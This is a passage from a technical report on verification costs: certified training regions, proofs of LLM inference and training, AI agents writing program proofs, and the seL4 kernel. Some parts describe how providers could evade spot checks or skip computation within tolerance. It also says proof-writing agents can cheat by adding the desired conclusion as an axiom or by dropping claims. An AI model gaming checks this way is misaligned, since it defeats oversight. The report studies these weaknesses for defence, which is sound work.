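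If the region is a set of intervals, enforcing it takes only two comparisons per parameter. In the one-parameter example, suppose an earlier task requires the prediction for x = 2 to stay between 2.3 and 2.6, so w must stay in [1.15, 1.3]. With a label of 3, the second update would move w to 1.32, and the safeguard would move it back to 1.3. But fitting the new label requires w = 1.5, so the model cannot learn it while the safeguard is in place.

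A region containing only the current parameters is safe but allows no learning, so most of the work goes into finding a large region. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues search for the largest region they can certify, using intervals or a similar simple shape, and can favour directions likely to help with later tasks. The search may stop at a region that is only locally best. If the specification concerns average performance on future data, the guarantee has a small probability of failing because they can check only a finite sample. After several tasks, an update must stay within the overlap of the regions certified for all of them, which can shrink but never grow as tasks are added.

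*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error how to act in each situation. It certifies a region of parameters where the system acts safely in a chosen set of situations. To make the search for this region practical, it replaces the yes-or-no safety condition with a smooth score. A high score proves that the system acts safely in a situation, but a system with a low score may be safe or unsafe.

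### How long a cheap certificate lasts

Interval bounds require so little computation that a developer can calculate them at every update and track their width. If an application can tolerate an uncertainty of 0.5 in the worked example's parameter, the interval certificate fails at the sixth update, although the true range never exceeds 0.1. Switching to exact bounds before then would preserve the guarantee. Lorenz and colleagues suggest using exact bounds where they matter most and faster approximations elsewhere.

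This could work for a brief adjustment of a model's last layer, where a few large batches may be enough. Training a large language model from scratch takes many thousands of updates to billions of parameters. Each interval update might still take only a few times as much computation as an ordinary one, but long before training finished, the bounds would very likely be too wide to prove anything. The exact methods are already hard to use with a few hundred parameters.

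## Measured cost of proving that a computation was run as claimed

Bounds on what training can produce are of little use if the developer ran a different training procedure. Customers of hosted language models face a similar problem, because they receive only text and the provider could save money by quietly using a smaller model than advertised. A service that routes requests between models could also make the swap, or an attacker could tamper with the reply, according to Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026).

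A customer or auditor can check someone else's run in four main ways.

| Method | Extra work for the provider | Work for the checker | What the checker must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | None | A full run | The second machine, and that both machines do not fail in the same way |
| Spot checks | Keeping a record of the run | A few randomly chosen steps | That any cheating affects many steps |
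| Bisection | Keeping a record, and answering questions if someone objects | One step for a referee, but a full run for anyone looking for errors | That at least one honest party repeats the run |
| Cryptographic proof | Tens to thousands of times the original run | Milliseconds to minutes | The cryptography and the checking program |

### Repetition and spot checks

Checking a run by repeating it doubles the total computation. The checker also needs everything that went into the run, including the model's parameters, which companies with closed models do not release.

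Spot checks take much less computation. The provider records the state of the computation after each step and publishes a commitment, a short cryptographic fingerprint that fixes the whole record. The checker then picks steps at random and repeats only those. If a fraction σ of the steps are wrong, the chance that k random checks find at least one of them is

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ

If a tenth of the steps are wrong, 44 random checks find an error with 99% probability, but if only one step in a million is wrong, even 10,000 checks find it only 1% of the time. One wrong step can be enough to change the result, because the provider can carry out every later step correctly from the false value. Setty, Blumberg and Walfish warned in *Toward practical and unconditional verification of remote computations* (2011) that a provider who understands the computation better than the customer can alter just the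 bits that matter.

Swapping the whole model is easier to catch because it makes almost every step wrong. For the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama-2-7B, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that committing to the record of a run took 5.8 milliseconds and checking one path through the network took 12 milliseconds. With zkLLM, a cryptographic proof system from 2024, proving a run of the same model took 388 seconds and checking the proof took 2.4 seconds. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes another lightweight method, which adds 0.97% to the run time for the provider and 0.12% for the checker on a 13-billion-parameter model.

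More checks are needed when a provider can test altered records before submitting one. In a proof that anyone can check later, no verifier is present to choose which steps to check, so a hash of the provider's own record determines them. A cheating provider can keep altering the record until the sample misses the errors. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts and requires the chance that any of them succeeds to stay below 2⁻⁴⁰, so each attempt may succeed with a probability of at most 2⁻¹⁰⁴. Catching a provider that gets half of the work wrong then takes 105 samples from each of three groups, and catching one that gets a tenth wrong takes 691 from each. The default is set to catch errors in half of the work, so a provider could skip slightly less than half on every reply and still pass.

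### Settling a dispute by bisection

Suppose a provider publishes the result of a run with 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 steps, and a challenger repeats the run and gets a different result. Each has a fingerprint of the computation's state after every step. They agree on the starting state and disagree on the final one, so there must be a step where they agree on the state before it and disagree on the state after it.

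A referee asks both for their fingerprint after step 524,288, halfway through. If the two match, the disagreement begins in the second half, and otherwise in the first. Each further question halves the remaining stretch. If the provider made an error at step 700,000, the search begins like this:

| Round | Step compared | Fingerprints | Remaining stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Match | 524,288 to 1,048,576 |
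| 2 | 786,432 | Differ | 524,288 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Match | 655,360 to 786,432 |

After 20 rounds, the parties agree on the state after step 699,999 but disagree on the state after step 700,000. The referee reruns step 700,000 and learns who is wrong. A run twice as long would need only one more round.

The referee does very little work, but the challenger has to repeat the whole run to detect an error. If no honest party with access to the program and its data does this, a false result is accepted. Customers also have to wait for the objection period to end, so bisection does not suit a controller that must act at once.

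### When honest machines disagree

Repetition and bisection both require two honest machines to get exactly the same result. With floating-point numbers they often don't, because rounding depends on the order of additions. The problem is worse for language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a rounding difference that changes one token can change the rest of the reply.

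In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab sent the same prompt 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters, set to always pick the most likely token. They received 80 different replies, all identical for the first 102 tokens. The main cause was that the server performed additions in a different order depending on how many requests it was processing together.

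Horace He and colleagues rewrote the GPU routines to keep the order of arithmetic operations fixed. On a model with 8 billion parameters, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the usual software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after they improved one routine. The improved version therefore took about 60% longer than the usual software. The method also requires both parties to use the same type of processor and the same software.

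Calculating with whole numbers removes the problem, because their sum is the same in any order, but it makes the model somewhat less accurate. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) converted Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to use only whole numbers. The two versions chose the same next token at 86.3% of positions in a test text, and the new version's perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 8.3% higher. For two newer models, the converted versions scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

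A provider who wants to prove its replies must then serve the whole-number version to customers. Song objects that a provider who keeps serving the ordinary version will be unable to prove some honest replies, because the two versions sometimes choose different tokens.

Checkers can instead accept small differences, but any tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding in honest runs also leaves room for cheating. A model uses part of its computation to weigh every earlier token, and most of those tokens barely affect the result. In tests on a model with 4 billion parameters, Song found that a provider who knew which tokens to ignore could stay within the tolerance while skipping 12–15% of the computation on texts of about 4,000 tokens, and 34–55% on texts of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens.

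### How a program becomes equations

A cryptographic proof avoids repeating any of the computation, but the provider must first express the run as arithmetic constraints. These are equations that use only addition and multiplication, on whole numbers that wrap round to 0 at a large prime p. Each addition or multiplication in the run becomes one equation, while most other operations need several.

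Take y = ReLU(u), where u is a whole number from −128 to 127. The equation

y(y − u) = 0

forces y to be either 0 or u. To show that it is the right one, the provider must also prove that neither y nor y − u is negative. It does this by writing each as a sum of eight bits:

y = b₀ + 2b₁ + 4b₂ + … + 128b₇

Each bit needs its own equation, b(b − 1) = 0, which only 0 and 1 satisfy. If u = −3, the correct answer y = 0 passes because y − u = 3 fits in eight bits, while the false answer y = −3 fails because −3 wraps round to p − 3, which is too large. The proof needs 19 equations and 16 additional numbers for an operation that a processor performs in one instruction.

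Newer systems replace many of these equations with lookups. They list every permitted input-output pair in a table, and the provider proves that each pair in its run appears there. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) uses tables with 65,536 entries for functions that have no simple form as equations, such as exponentials.

Because sums wrap round at p, a provider could also pass off a wrong result as the true sum. If p were 101, for example, 60 + 60 would equal 19. Solberg's prime is about 2.1 billion, which is small enough for fast arithmetic, but sums inside a language model can come close to it. Each equation therefore needs bounds showing that neither side can reach p.

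All of this multiplies the provider's work. For a text of 16,384 tokens, Solberg's system has to commit to about 600 billion numbers and prove about 700 billion lookups. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, add that AI chips get most of their speed from special units for low-precision matrix multiplication, and proof systems hardly use these units. Proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) also takes a lot of GPU memory, about 2.9 terabytes in total for a model with 7 billion parameters. It fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the system processes one layer at a time.

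### The first working systems

Setty and colleagues built one of the first working systems in 2011. To prove that it had multiplied two m × m matrices correctly, the provider did about 12m times the work of the multiplication itself, or 2,400 times for m = 200. The customer saved work only if m was above about 600, and only after a set-up that required heavy computation. The system was still a great improvement on the group's earlier designs, which had needed more than 100 billion times too much computation.

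Walfish and Blumberg later compared several systems on the same hardware. Multiplying two 128 × 128 matrices without a proof took 3.5 milliseconds, less time than any of the systems needed to check a proof of the result. The most efficient provers did 10 to 100 times as much work as plain execution, but they worked only for computations with a very regular structure.

For general programs, the Pepper Project's *Summary of performance* reports that the provider does between a thousand and a million times as much work as plain execution requires. Checking saved enough work to make up for the checker's set-up for each program only after tens or hundreds of thousands of runs. The systems could handle only programs of up to several million steps. Walfish and Blumberg called them "basically toys", though they thought the overhead might be acceptable for a spacecraft, where correctness matters far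 more than computing time.

### Proofs of language model inference

Recent systems can prove runs of models with billions of parameters. These measurements come from different machines and cover texts of different lengths.

| System | Model | Proving time | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| ZKTorch (2025) | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | 2,645 seconds | 100 seconds |
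| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 92.5 seconds | 19 seconds |

The result in *ZKTorch* (2025) comes from a general tool that also handles image and speech models, whereas zkLLM and Sable are specific to language models. After adjusting for model size and text length, Solberg estimates that Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM.

A single proof could cover a model's whole reply, because once the reply exists, the model can process all the text in one pass and recompute its prediction at every position. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM takes 803 seconds to prove a pass over 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. Proving a reply of 2,000 tokens could therefore take under 15 minutes, plus the time to commit to the parameters, which the provider can do once and reuse. Some older estimates are far longer than necessary. *DiFR* (2025), for example, cites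 a calculation of 18 days for a reply of that length, which counts a separate 803-second proof for every token.

Sable takes 92.5 seconds to prove the processing of 4,096 tokens on one GPU. Processing the same text without a proof takes about two seconds, so the proof takes 41 to 50 times as long. At public GPU prices, the proof costs 6.4 cents and the plain run about 0.14 cents. The multiple would be smaller relative to generating a reply, because writing one token at a time usually takes longer than reading a finished text.

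Checking the proof takes 19 seconds, which is also longer than the plain run, so a checker with the same GPU and the model's parameters could repeat the run in less time. The proof is for people who have neither, since checking it takes one core of an ordinary processor and does not require the parameters. Each proof is a 135-megabyte download.

Sable is not zero-knowledge, so its proofs reveal more than the truth of the claim. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would be enough to leak a closed model's parameters. FlashProve, which Anthropic released in November 2026, keeps the parameters hidden. It proves runs of Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400.7 billion parameters and uses 16.15 billion of them for each token. According to Solberg, one GPU proves about 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 texts, each 1,024 tokens long. Song says proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as processing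 the text on a fast commercial set-up, and Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a range of 70 to 95.

A Sable proof covers every token of a reply, including the random choices and the decision to stop, while a FlashProve proof by default covers only the one token that follows the text. FlashProve has the stronger guarantee against design errors, because its developers proved the protocol sound in Lean. They have only tested the programs that carry out the protocol, so users must still trust those programs.

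Ratios for single components can be misleading. Wang reports that, at the width of the small language model GPT-2, proving one part of a layer takes about 26 times as long as running it. Proving that part takes 6.3 seconds at any width, but proving attention, the part that relates tokens to each other, takes 184 seconds even at a third of GPT-2's width.

Proofs could require less computation if the provider had to prove only a sample of the steps. Song's design uses this approach and leaves the provider's usual floating-point software unchanged. However, its prototype needed 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

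### Proofs of training

Proving training is harder because each update includes both a forward and a backward pass, and training takes thousands of updates. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists the costs of earlier systems. Kaizen (2024) takes 882 seconds to prove one update of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters, and the proof takes 0.13 seconds to check. At that rate, proving 10,000 updates would take 102 days. A system for certifying that training protected people's privacy took 100 hours for a model with 41,000 parameters, and the checker had to stay connected throughout.

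Fine-tuning is easier to prove if the developer freezes the original parameters and trains only a small set of added ones. Xia and colleagues report 122 to 249 seconds of proving per update for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the update itself. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 16.8 seconds per update, or 31.2 seconds with twice as many added parameters per layer. The provider would need 47 hours to produce proofs for 10,000 updates, which the paper's system can then merge into a single proof that a laptop checks in 0.13 seconds.

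Liang and colleagues have the developer prove the finished model's test score instead of its training. The developer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the test texts, so the developer cannot tune the model to them. The researchers added up the measured times of the main operations and estimated that proving takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Proving time does not depend on how long the training lasted, but the proof does not reveal which data or method the developer used.

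### A correct run can still be unsafe

These proofs all show that someone ran the stated computation, but not that running it was safe. A provider can prove the computation behind a backdoored reply, or behind an update that used poisoned data, as easily as any other. Liang and colleagues caution against treating even a proved test score as a broader guarantee of safety.

Proving a safety property of a network requires a separate calculation, such as a bound on the network's outputs, and the owner can then prove that this calculation was correct. *Certified but Private* (2026) does this for CROWN bounds, so the owner of a secret network can show that it is robust without revealing its parameters. For a classifier of handwritten digits with three layers of 20 units, the ordinary computation, including the bounds, took about 0.01 seconds and the proof took 45 seconds, nearly all of it for lookups.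 Because the proof takes several thousand times as long as the computation, it is practical only for networks that can already be certified quickly.

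## Experiments with AI agents that write program proofs

Ordinary programs are easier to specify than neural networks, but proving them correct used to require scarce experts. AI agents, which are language models that can run other programs and read the results, now write many of these proofs. An agent's work is easier to price than a person's, because AI companies charge for every token a model reads or writes.

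### How an agent finds a proof

An agent starts from a specification, writes code and a proof, and submits them to a proof checker such as Dafny or Lean. If the checker rejects the proof, the agent reads the error message, changes the proof or the code, and tries again until the checker accepts the proof or the agent runs out of time or money.

Suppose a program starts with x = 0 and y = 0, then repeatedly adds y to x and 1 to y. The specification requires that x is never negative. To prove this, the agent needs an invariant, a statement that is true at the start and, if true before a repetition, is still true after it. The agent first tries x ≥ 0. The checker rejects this because the invariant allows x = 0 and y = −1, and the next repetition would make x negative. The program never reaches those values, but the proof has to rule them out. The agent adds the condition y ≥ 0. If x and y are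 both at least 0, so are x + y and y + 1, and the checker accepts the new invariant.

The checker needs only a little algebra for each attempt, while the agent has to find the missing condition. In large systems, such conditions can involve many parts of the program, and no method finds them in every case.

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) measured the work of both writing proofs and checking them in *LARK*. Their agents proved that GPU kernels, the low-level programs that do most of a neural network's arithmetic, compute the same results as simpler reference programs, assuming exact arithmetic. On five of the harder kernels, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 wrote an average of 1.7 million tokens per kernel and read 107 million, mostly because the agent rereads the conversation at every turn. The proof checker, Lean, took only 6 to 8 minutes per run to check the model's attempts. When the researchers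 introduced 42 errors into verified kernels, the system rejected every faulty version.

More attempts and better tools greatly increase the success rate. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 423 specifications in Lean. With five attempts and no reasoning before each answer, the model solved 24.6%. When it could reason, build on earlier attempts and search a library of theorems, it solved 60.3% within ten calls and 95.0% within 50. The first set-up cost about 23 cents per solved task and the second about 26 cents, although the second figure excludes the charge for rereading the conversation.

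A checker accepts any valid proof of the statement it receives, so the surrounding software must stop the agent from changing that statement. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes checks that reject a proof if the agent has skipped a step with a placeholder command or silently dropped one of the claims.

### The proposal to publish verification burden

Some proof engineers want everyone who publishes experiments with proof-writing agents to report the verification burden, which is the number of tokens used to write the proof divided by the number used to write the code. They suggest measuring it in two separate runs with the same model and tools. In the first, an agent writes code that meets a specification and passes basic tests. In the second, the agent receives the specification and the finished code and writes the proof. If the first run uses 20,000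 tokens and the second uses 300,000, including failed attempts, the burden is 15.

Researchers would repeat this on many tasks and publish the median and the spread, because a few very hard proofs can dominate an average. From experience rather than data, supporters of the proposal expect the burden to vary by a factor of 3 to 10 between problems in one area and by a factor of 10 to 100 between areas. Better figures would help people who plan safeguards for AI systems decide which parts of a system they have the resources to prove.

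FVAPPS, VERINA and CLEVER all test code writing and proof writing in separate stages, so they could have reported the tokens used in each, but none did. CLEVER did report the success rate for each stage, along with the length of the proofs and the time taken to find them.

Two later studies come closer. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Claude and GPT-5.4 typically read 0.6 to 1.7 million tokens per attempt at a verified programming task in Lean. Writing the code or specification took only a small share of those tokens, which suggests a burden well above 1. Attempts that reached the one-hour time limit cost about $11 each.

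In *Quantitative Comparison of Credible Compilation and Verification In Coding Agent Compiler Development* (2026), coding agents built two versions of several compiler components, one with a proof for all inputs and one that produced a certificate for each run. In three comparisons, the version with the proof took 25.0, 8.8 and 10.2 times as many tokens to develop.

A minimum burden can be calculated from these figures if plain code with basic tests would have taken no more tokens than the version with certificates. If the version with certificates took C tokens in the first comparison, the proved version took 25C. Plain code would account for at most C of those, leaving at least 24C for the proof, a burden of at least 24. The same calculation gives at least 7.8 and 9.2 for the other two comparisons. The proved versions did not have to produce or check certificates, but they still ran substantially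 slower than the optimisations in the versions with certificates.

### What a proof costs

*VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) contains 849 proof tasks from eight real systems written in the programming language Rust, including an operating system and storage software. Each task supplies the code and an average of 498 lines of specification, and the agent has to write the proof. For 460 of the tasks, the original developers had divided the proof into smaller results, called lemmas. The standard version includes the statements of these lemmas, while a harder version removes them.

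| Model | Lemmas supplied | Tasks | Proved | Average cost per task | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Yes | 849 | 81% | $5.6 | 7 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 849 | 94% | $13.7 | 15 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | No | 460 | 57% | $10.8 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 460 | 87% | $52.0 | 31 minutes |

These averages include failures. Without supplied lemmas, Sonnet cost about $19 per solved task and Opus about $60. Using Opus instead of Sonnet for all the tasks cost $41.2 more per task and raised the success rate by 30 percentage points, which is about $137 for each additional proof.

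On the hardest project, which manages groups of servers, Opus solved only 41% of the tasks without lemmas, at an average of $96 each. One failed attempt there cost more than $500. Yang and colleagues doubt that many developers would pay such prices, especially if they had to pay again every time they edited a function.

Sonnet's first attempt was correct in only 3% of tasks. Its successful proofs added a median of 24 lines, compared with 9 in the developers' proofs of the same functions, partly because it included steps that the verifier could derive automatically.

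Both models date from 2025, and later papers report much lower costs, though often for easier tasks. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) reports a median of $1.20 per proof and a maximum of $5.67 for programs from a benchmark based on programming contests. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) describes a small open model trained specifically to write proofs. With five rounds of corrections, it solved 49% of its test tasks at $0.61 each. Sonnet 4.5 solved 46% without corrections, at $8.04 each.

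### Two agents on the same specifications

*Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) describes a programming language, released in September 2026, in which the programmer writes only a specification. An AI agent writes both the program, in Dafny, and the proof that it meets the specification.

The agent must also prove that the specification allows only one output for each input. For example, a specification for finding the largest number in a list requires the result to be in the list and at least as large as every entry. If r and s both qualify, then r ≥ s and s ≥ r, so they are equal.

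The researchers gave two agents specifications for three programs: a Sudoku solver, a data compressor that finds the shortest encoding in a given format, and an interpreter for a small programming language. One agent ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and the other ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Both completed all the required proofs. The table describes the first version of each program that passed.

| Program | Model | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof divided by code | Cost of code and proof |
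|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | Fable 5.1 | 303 | 929 | 3.1 | $51 |
| Sudoku solver | GPT-6 Astra | 76 | 348 | 4.6 | $4.31 |
| Compressor | Fable 5.1 | 448 | 2,339 | 5.2 | $236 |
| Compressor | GPT-6 Astra | 72 | 206 | 2.9 | $8.87 |
| Interpreter | Fable 5.1 | 257 | 655 | 2.5 | $73 |
| Interpreter | GPT-6 Astra | 187 | 395 | 2.1 | $3.02 |

The first versions cost about $360 with Fable 5.1 and $16 with Astra. Each agent then had one round to make its programs faster, which brought the totals to $1,026 and $47. The work took 21 hours with Fable 5.1 and 33 minutes with Astra. Henniger and colleagues caution that the costs are not directly comparable, because most of Fable's total comes from storing the conversation for reuse, a cost that Astra's logs do not record. They calculated both totals from list prices but used flat-rate subscriptions.

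The costs cover code and proof together, so they do not show the burden of verification separately. The ratio of proof lines to code lines is only a rough proxy for it. When the Fable agent made its interpreter faster, the ratio fell from 2.5 to 1.8 because the code grew more than the proof, yet this round of work cost $546, over seven times as much as the first version. The ratio also varies widely between projects. *SafeJIT* (2026) reports about 75 lines of Lean for every line of C.

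Astra's programs were much slower. After the optimisation round, its Sudoku solver took 47.8 seconds on a set of hard puzzles, while Fable's took 0.13 seconds. Astra's first compressor crashed on all three test files because it ran out of stack space, the memory a program uses for nested function calls. The proofs did not rule out either problem, because the specifications set no limits on time or memory.

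### Success at a given cost

Agents that solve different tasks at different prices are hard to compare. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) therefore counted how many problems each system solved at every spending limit from $0 to $30 per problem, and compared costs only on problems that both systems had solved. Including failures in the cost comparison would have favoured agents that gave up early or cheated, for example by adding the desired conclusion as an axiom.

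CoCo-Prover, a system published in October 2026, aims to use language-model reasoning only where it is needed. It first tries to prove each step with ordinary software. For the remaining steps, a language model decides whether to write a proof directly, look for a lemma that several steps could share, or abandon an approach that is failing. The model also decides how much reasoning to use.

With OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra, CoCo-Prover solved all 161 problems in the CLEVER benchmark, all 189 in VERINA and 69 of the 77 in AlgoVeri. The strongest competing system, Humanize, solved 157 of the CLEVER problems. On those 157, CoCo-Prover spent $94.4 and Humanize $136.6, a saving of 31%. On AlgoVeri the saving was only 1.3%. Two other systems solved few additional problems once the spending limit rose above about $5 per problem.

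CoCo-Prover has a component that proposes shared lemmas. In a test on 30 problems with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, removing this component raised the cost by 42% and left three problems unsolved. Proofs in VeruSAGE-Bench also cost more when the agent had to find the lemmas itself.

A cheaper model was often enough for small programs. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, CoCo-Prover solved all of VERINA for $80, compared with $245 for GPT-5.6-Terra. But on Vero's proof-only tasks, where proofs depend on code across a whole library, it solved 14% with the DeepSeek model, 53.5% with GPT-5.6-Terra and 60.5% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. General coding agents solved at most 7%. The code and theorems were fixed in advance, so these experiments measure only the cost of the proofs.

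### Proofs of weak specifications

A proof may also take little work because it proves very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced an earlier system for writing verified programs in Dafny, using Claude Opus 4.7. They collected ten solutions to each of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard set of short programming tasks. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the 1,640 solutions.

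Only 1.9% of the accepted solutions had a postcondition that referred to a predicate or function defined in the specification. Another 3.4% had postconditions without such a reference, and 94.7% had no postcondition at all. For the last group, Dafny checked basic properties, such as that the program always finishes, but not that it returns the right answer. The original system's instructions requested example tests rather than postconditions, and Dafny assumes the expected results of these tests instead of proving them. The proofs therefore did not establish that the programs worked, though most probably did, since 92.6% of all the solutions passed HumanEval's basic tests.

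A postcondition that refers to the specification can still be too weak. Vempaty and colleagues give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. Its specification defines a predicate, MaxCorrect, which requires only that the result is not negative. Dafny therefore accepts a program that always returns 0, even though the right answer for [5, 3, 7] is 7.

Djinnlang would reject this specification, because 0 and 7 both satisfy it. But a specification that allows only one answer can still be wrong. One that mistakenly required the smallest number would allow only 3, and an agent could prove that a program returning 3 meets the specification.

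The researchers warn that a missing reference does not show that a proof is empty. A postcondition can state a useful requirement directly, for example that the result is twice the input, without mentioning anything defined elsewhere. Conversely, a predicate may be true of every result even if its name suggests a real requirement. Their check for references takes less than 10 milliseconds per component, but it cannot determine whether a specification expresses what the user wanted.

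They then tested their own system, which requires every proved component to refer to its specification. On two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the fully verified programs still failed hidden tests. Possible causes include weak specifications, errors in the tests, and errors in the translation from Dafny to Rust.

On one of these sets, 1,316 solutions were verified and passed the tests. The researchers checked whether each solution's specification accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones. Only 535, or 41%, passed this and the benchmark's other checks. The remaining programs may well be correct, but some were proved against specifications that would also have accepted wrong results.

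Verification burden leaves out the cost of writing a specification, because the code and the proof both start from a finished one. For the CLEVER benchmark, people took an average of about 25 minutes to write each specification and 15 minutes to review it. At $60 an hour, that comes to $40 per specification, while CoCo-Prover's proofs for the same benchmark cost about 62 cents each with GPT-5.6-Terra.

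## Case reports from software projects that were proved correct

A benchmark task ends when the checker accepts the proof, but the developers of a working product also have to build tools, fix the bugs that the proof exposes, and repair the proof whenever the program changes. Reports from complete projects give a better idea of this work than benchmarks do. The most detailed report comes from a team that wrote its proofs largely by hand.

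### The seL4 kernel

An operating system's kernel controls the hardware directly, so a bug in it can damage anything else on the machine. seL4 is a small kernel with 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. In 2009 its developers, at the Australian research organisation NICTA, completed a proof that the C code always follows its specification, which implies, among other things, that the kernel never crashes. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, the proof is 200,000 lines long and covers 7,500 lines of C, about 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The proof leaves out the assembly code and the code that starts the machine.

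The developers first wrote a prototype in Haskell, a programming language well suited to mathematical reasoning, and automatically translated it into a detailed design for the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. Proving that this design follows a more abstract specification took 8 person-years, and about 80% of that work concerned invariants. Proving that the C code follows the design took another 3 person-years.

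Testing and early use had found 16 bugs in the C code, and the proof found another 144. Most were simple slips. For example, the hardware uses the value 0xFF to signal that no interrupt is waiting, but one line of code checked for a different value.

People often quote the effort of proving the kernel correct as 20 person-years, or as five times the effort of writing it. Both figures are consistent with *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014), but they count different things. Designing, writing, documenting and testing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and the ratio depends on how much of the other work counts as proof.

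| What counts as proof work | Person-years | Divided by 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The team's estimate for a similar new kernel | 6 | 2.7 |
| The two proofs about seL4 | 11 | 5.0 |
| Those proofs, the formal models and general-purpose tools | 20.5 | 9.3 |
| All of the above for seL4, plus later proofs about security, speed-ups, set-up and compiled code | 29 | 13.2 |

The general-purpose tools took 9 person-years, and later projects can reuse them. The figures for the original proof are rough estimates, since the team tracked its hours weekly only for some of the later work.

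Even the full original cost was low by the standards of high-security software. Klein and colleagues put it at $362 per line of code, including writing the kernel. By an industry rule of thumb, software certified at the second-highest level of Common Criteria, an international security certification scheme, costs $1,000 per line, even though that level requires less proof than the kernel received.

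The later security proofs took less work because they could build on the first one. Once the team had proved that the C code follows the abstract specification, it could prove some further properties by reasoning about the specification alone. Proving that programs can't change data without permission took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what the team estimated for a proof directly on the C code.

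### Repairing the proof after a change

By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, and the team had kept them up to date through years of changes to the kernel. After each change, the proof assistant rechecks everything and identifies the parts that need repair.

Small optimisations that took about a day to write took two or three days to verify. A new system call, which lets a program request several existing kernel operations at once, took a day to build and less than a quarter of a person-month to verify. Interrupts and a new way of managing memory took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify, or about a third of the time previously spent on verification.

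The number of changed lines was a poor guide to the effort needed to update a proof. In the seL4 kernel, a program needs a capability, a kind of digital permit, to use any resource. The developers added a capability that the kernel creates when a message arrives and deletes after the reply. This affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke invariants about how capabilities are created and deleted. The team had to find new invariants and prove that every kernel operation preserved them, which took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

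This effort partly replaces other work. Klein and colleagues report that the verified code does not need bug fixes, which are otherwise a common kind of change. An invariant from the proof also let the developers shorten one optimisation from about 20 lines to one.

### A compiler and a blockchain

A compiler translates a program into machine code, and a bug in the compiler can break a program whose source code is correct. CompCert is a C compiler with a proof that the code it produces behaves as the source program allows. Its proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

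Researchers also tested CompCert with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, to look for cases in which it produced wrong code. They spent about six years of processor time on CompCert, according to seL4's proofs page. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler they had tested in which Csmith could find no such error.

Compiler proofs have since become much quicker to write. CertiRocq is a verified compiler for the language of Rocq, the proof assistant formerly called Coq. Experts took several months to write a 4,200-line proof for one of its components. Zoe Paraskevopoulou then guided an AI agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, through a proof for a closely related component. The agent wrote the whole proof, about 6,000 lines, in 94.5 hours. It had the experts' proof as a template, so the comparison does not show how long the agent would have taken to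 invent the method.

A proof about a system's design can take far less work than one about its code. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a design proof for a blockchain, in which many computers agree on a list of transactions. The computers accept a transaction before they execute it, so they must be sure the sender will still be able to pay the fee. This is harder to guarantee because the rules sometimes let an account spend part of the balance it normally has to keep in reserve.

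In July 2025, the developers spent four person-weeks proving by hand that every accepted transaction can pay its fee. They think agents might now do more than 95% of that work. But the proof covers a mathematical model of the rules, so a programmer could still make a mistake when turning the rules into code.

### A kernel proved with AI agents

A more recent kernel proof shows how much coding agents have changed the work. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) report verifying xv6, a small teaching kernel with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, in 102 days with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. That is about seven person-months if both worked throughout, including the time spent developing a new proof framework. Unlike seL4, xv6 was not designed for verification.

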